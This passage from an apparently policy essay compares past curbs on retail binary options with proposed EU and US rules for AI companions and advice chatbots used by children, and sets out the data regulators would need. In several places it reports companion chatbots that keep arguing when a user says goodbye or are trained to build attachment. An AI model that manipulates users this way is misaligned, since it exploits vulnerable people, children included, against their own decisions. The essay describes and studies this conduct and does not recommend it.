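These duties would cover general chatbots as well as companions, which matters because children confide in both. In June 2026, YouGov surveyed 970 French people aged 11 to 17 for the research institute interface. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, reports that 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds used general-purpose AI at least weekly. Of those in that age group who used generative AI, 14% confided in it. A ban limited to products sold as companions would miss many of these conversations. Companies also concentrate their lobbying on how laws define the products they cover. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot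 safety laws*, found technology companies trying to shape state bills to exempt some of their main products.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that lawmakers are copying age checks and blanket bans that have already failed on social media. Ambrose, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US policy institute, prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, so that children keep access to useful tools. The French survey weakens the case for parental controls, because parents put weekly use among 11- and 12-year-olds at 26%, well below what the children reported, but it does not show that age checks would work better. The closest thing to a trial of an age limit is the one Character.AI has run since November 2025, but the company has not published figures on where its teenage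 users went.

A design rule that limits memory can backfire. Forgetting should weaken a user's attachment, because a companion that recalls yesterday's argument feels more like a friend. But a child who mentioned suicide yesterday may need the chatbot to remember it today. The safety exception covers this case if the system can recognize which memories matter. Roeingh also points out that the friendliness can come from how developers train the underlying model, which Article 14 does not expressly address.

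### App stores, advert platforms and banks

Regulating the companies between seller and customer works when there are many sellers and few gatekeepers. ASIC's 2019 warning to licensed brokers is one example, and advert checks and payment delays apply the same idea to investment fraud. Hundreds of companion apps earn revenue, but most phone users get their apps from Apple or Google. The KIDS Act would also cover app stores, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

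The Digital Fairness Act would also bar influencers from promoting products that firms cannot legally advertise, and would require brands to make sure the influencers they pay comply. This would seem to cover an influencer who promotes binary options to the European public.

A gatekeeper can check the seller of an AI trading product against a register of authorized firms. No such register exists for AI companions or general advice products, so an app store would have to judge each one itself. It would probably remove too many, because it would lose almost nothing by removing a small app but could lose a great deal in a scandal. Duties on gatekeepers are therefore a strong remedy for fake trading products, but they would probably block many legitimate products of other kinds.

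### Banning a product or a feature

Regulators could justify banning retail binary options because the price made almost every regular customer a likely loser. That reasoning does not apply to AI companions or advice. Some trials found that companions relieved loneliness, at least briefly, and a chatbot's medical answer may be the best one a person can afford. Banning these products for all adults would remove much that is useful, so individual features are better candidates for a ban.

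The AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only where significant harm is at least likely. That is hard to show for a companion chatbot, since each message may be harmless on its own and the harm may take months to build up. Roeingh notes that the drafters did not have relationships with chatbots in mind. So far, authorities acting against companion firms have mostly used older laws.

The Digital Fairness Act would remove the need to prove harm for ten blacklisted practices, including fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An AI companion that keeps arguing when a user says goodbye resembles the last of these, although regulators or courts would have to decide whether a conversation counts. The Commission could also add practices to the list without a new act of parliament. This power comes closest to the product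 intervention power that ESMA used, but it applies to a sales or design practice rather than a whole product. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a legal dispute over how much of this power lawmakers can give the Commission.

According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions.

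### The data a ban would need

Before restricting binary options, ESMA had to show a significant threat to investors that existing rules did not address. It could do so because firms' records contained the stake, result and date of every trade. An AI trading product that places real trades produces the same records, so a law could require its seller to publish the percentage of losing accounts, as CFD firms do. For other AI products, somebody would first have to decide what to count:

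| What regulators knew about binary options | Equivalent for a companion | Equivalent for an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accounts that lost money | Share of users who became lonelier or more distressed than they would have without it | Share of answers that were wrong, by subject and seriousness |
| Average loss per account | Change in well-being, hours used and money spent | Money lost or treatment delayed after a wrong answer |
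| Trades per client | Messages sent after the user said goodbye | High-stakes questions per user |
| Sellers' revenue from losses | Revenue from the heaviest users | Revenue from paid recommendations |

Average usage would hide the people most at risk. Suppose that 95 of 100 users talk to an AI companion for ten minutes a day and the other five talk for six hours. Those five account for about two thirds of the total time, yet the average is under 28 minutes, which sounds harmless. A regulator would need to see the whole distribution, as ESMA did when it looked at how many trades clients made.

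It is also much harder to tell what a companion caused. A €500 loss on binary options comes directly from the trades, but a companion user who became lonelier might have done so anyway. Only a comparison group can show whether the companion made a difference. Firms could randomly assign new users to get access now or in three months, or randomly vary one feature, such as the reply to a goodbye. A trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to reliably detect a change in loneliness of a twentieth of a standard deviation. The 21-day companion trial, with about 90 in each group, could reliably detect only a change roughly eight times as large. The larger trial would involve just over 1% of users at a firm with a million.

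Regulators could collect some evidence without the firms' help. De Freitas and colleagues used simulated users to measure manipulative replies to goodbyes, and anyone can give an AI adviser a standard set of questions. These audits protect privacy because nobody reads real conversations. They show what a product does, but not how its users fare over a year.

None of the AI laws described so far requires firms to report these outcomes, and California's count of crisis referrals comes closest. The KIDS Act would go further by making providers assess risks before release and monitor them afterward. But a company's internal monitoring does not by itself give regulators comparable figures, and the proposal does not define when attachment becomes dependency. Attachment has no clear dividing line like the zero that separates profit from loss on a trading account. ASIC and AFM concluded that regulators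 must test and monitor disclosure in the real world. The same applies to these remedies, because lawmakers need data on outcomes to know which features to ban.

### Where the measures stand

By early December 2026, most of the stronger rules for AI products were still proposals:

| Measure | Stage | Main protection beyond disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 | Ban on manipulation likely to cause significant harm |
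| EU KIDS Act | Proposed in September 2026 | Design limits on chatbots open to minors |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | Bans on manipulative interfaces, off switch for addictive features |
| New York S 9051 | Passed by lawmakers in June 2026 | No companion chatbots for under-18s |
| US House package | Passed by the House in June 2026 | Children's online safety measures |
| US Senate bills | Four advanced by a committee after the House vote | Limits on addictive design and chatbots for children |

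The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after it entered into force, a period that EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes as short for a law that could require changes to almost every consumer website. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on it. If they agree, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in cases that it investigates itself, twice the AI Act's maximum percentage for failing to tell users that they are dealing with a machine.

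Members of Congress disagree about how strict the rules should be. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Senators have also introduced separate bipartisan bills. One, by John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would create a federal framework for children's safety and privacy on chatbots, as Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reports. Another, by Andy Kim and Jon Husted, would ban chatbots from having romantic interactions with children or encouraging them to harm themselves, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Ambrose counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns of a patchwork of laws that would be costly to follow and would still protect children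 poorly.

### The case against stronger rules

Every rule that protects people who ignore warnings also restricts people who have read them and disagree. When Replika removed erotic role-play, adults who had chosen it and knew it was artificial lost something they valued. A housebound user may prefer a companion that remembers everything and keeps the conversation going. The eleven Australians who wrote to defend binary options were in a similar position, but ASIC could answer them with figures on how customers fared. No regulator yet has such figures for AI companions, so the argument for letting users choose is stronger there. It is much weaker for children, and for features users don't know about, such as hidden sponsorship, which they haven't chosen.

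Public support for regulation is real but hard to measure. In a consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, 70% of respondents wanted binding rules on addictive design, according to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* (2025), but people who answer consultations tend to have strong views. The Commission estimates that its proposals could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer harm each year, about €30 per person in the EU. That estimate includes the value of lost time, which depends on judging that the time was wasted.

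Stronger rules also cost small firms more relative to their size. Monitoring thousands of users over months is routine for a company like Google but a serious burden for a start-up, so the KIDS Act would exempt micro and small enterprises from monitoring after release. An app with 40 employees can still have a great many users, and the exemption removes the check most likely to reveal dependency. An exemption based on the number of users would protect children better. Firms also face overlapping laws. Galissaire (2026) points out in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that platforms open to minors already have safety duties under the EU's Digital Services Act.

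Users could leave for products outside the rules, as some CFD customers did. A foreign companion app that ignores European law may be more manipulative than the one it replaces, and it also keeps the user's secrets. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer has no company profiting from their attention and no one reading their messages, but also no crisis referral, age check or legal claim. The proposed rules can do little about downloaded models, but running one takes some effort, so many people who would use a companion by default will probably stay with the apps. For them, a rule on how the app behaves would apply whether or not they had read a disclosure.
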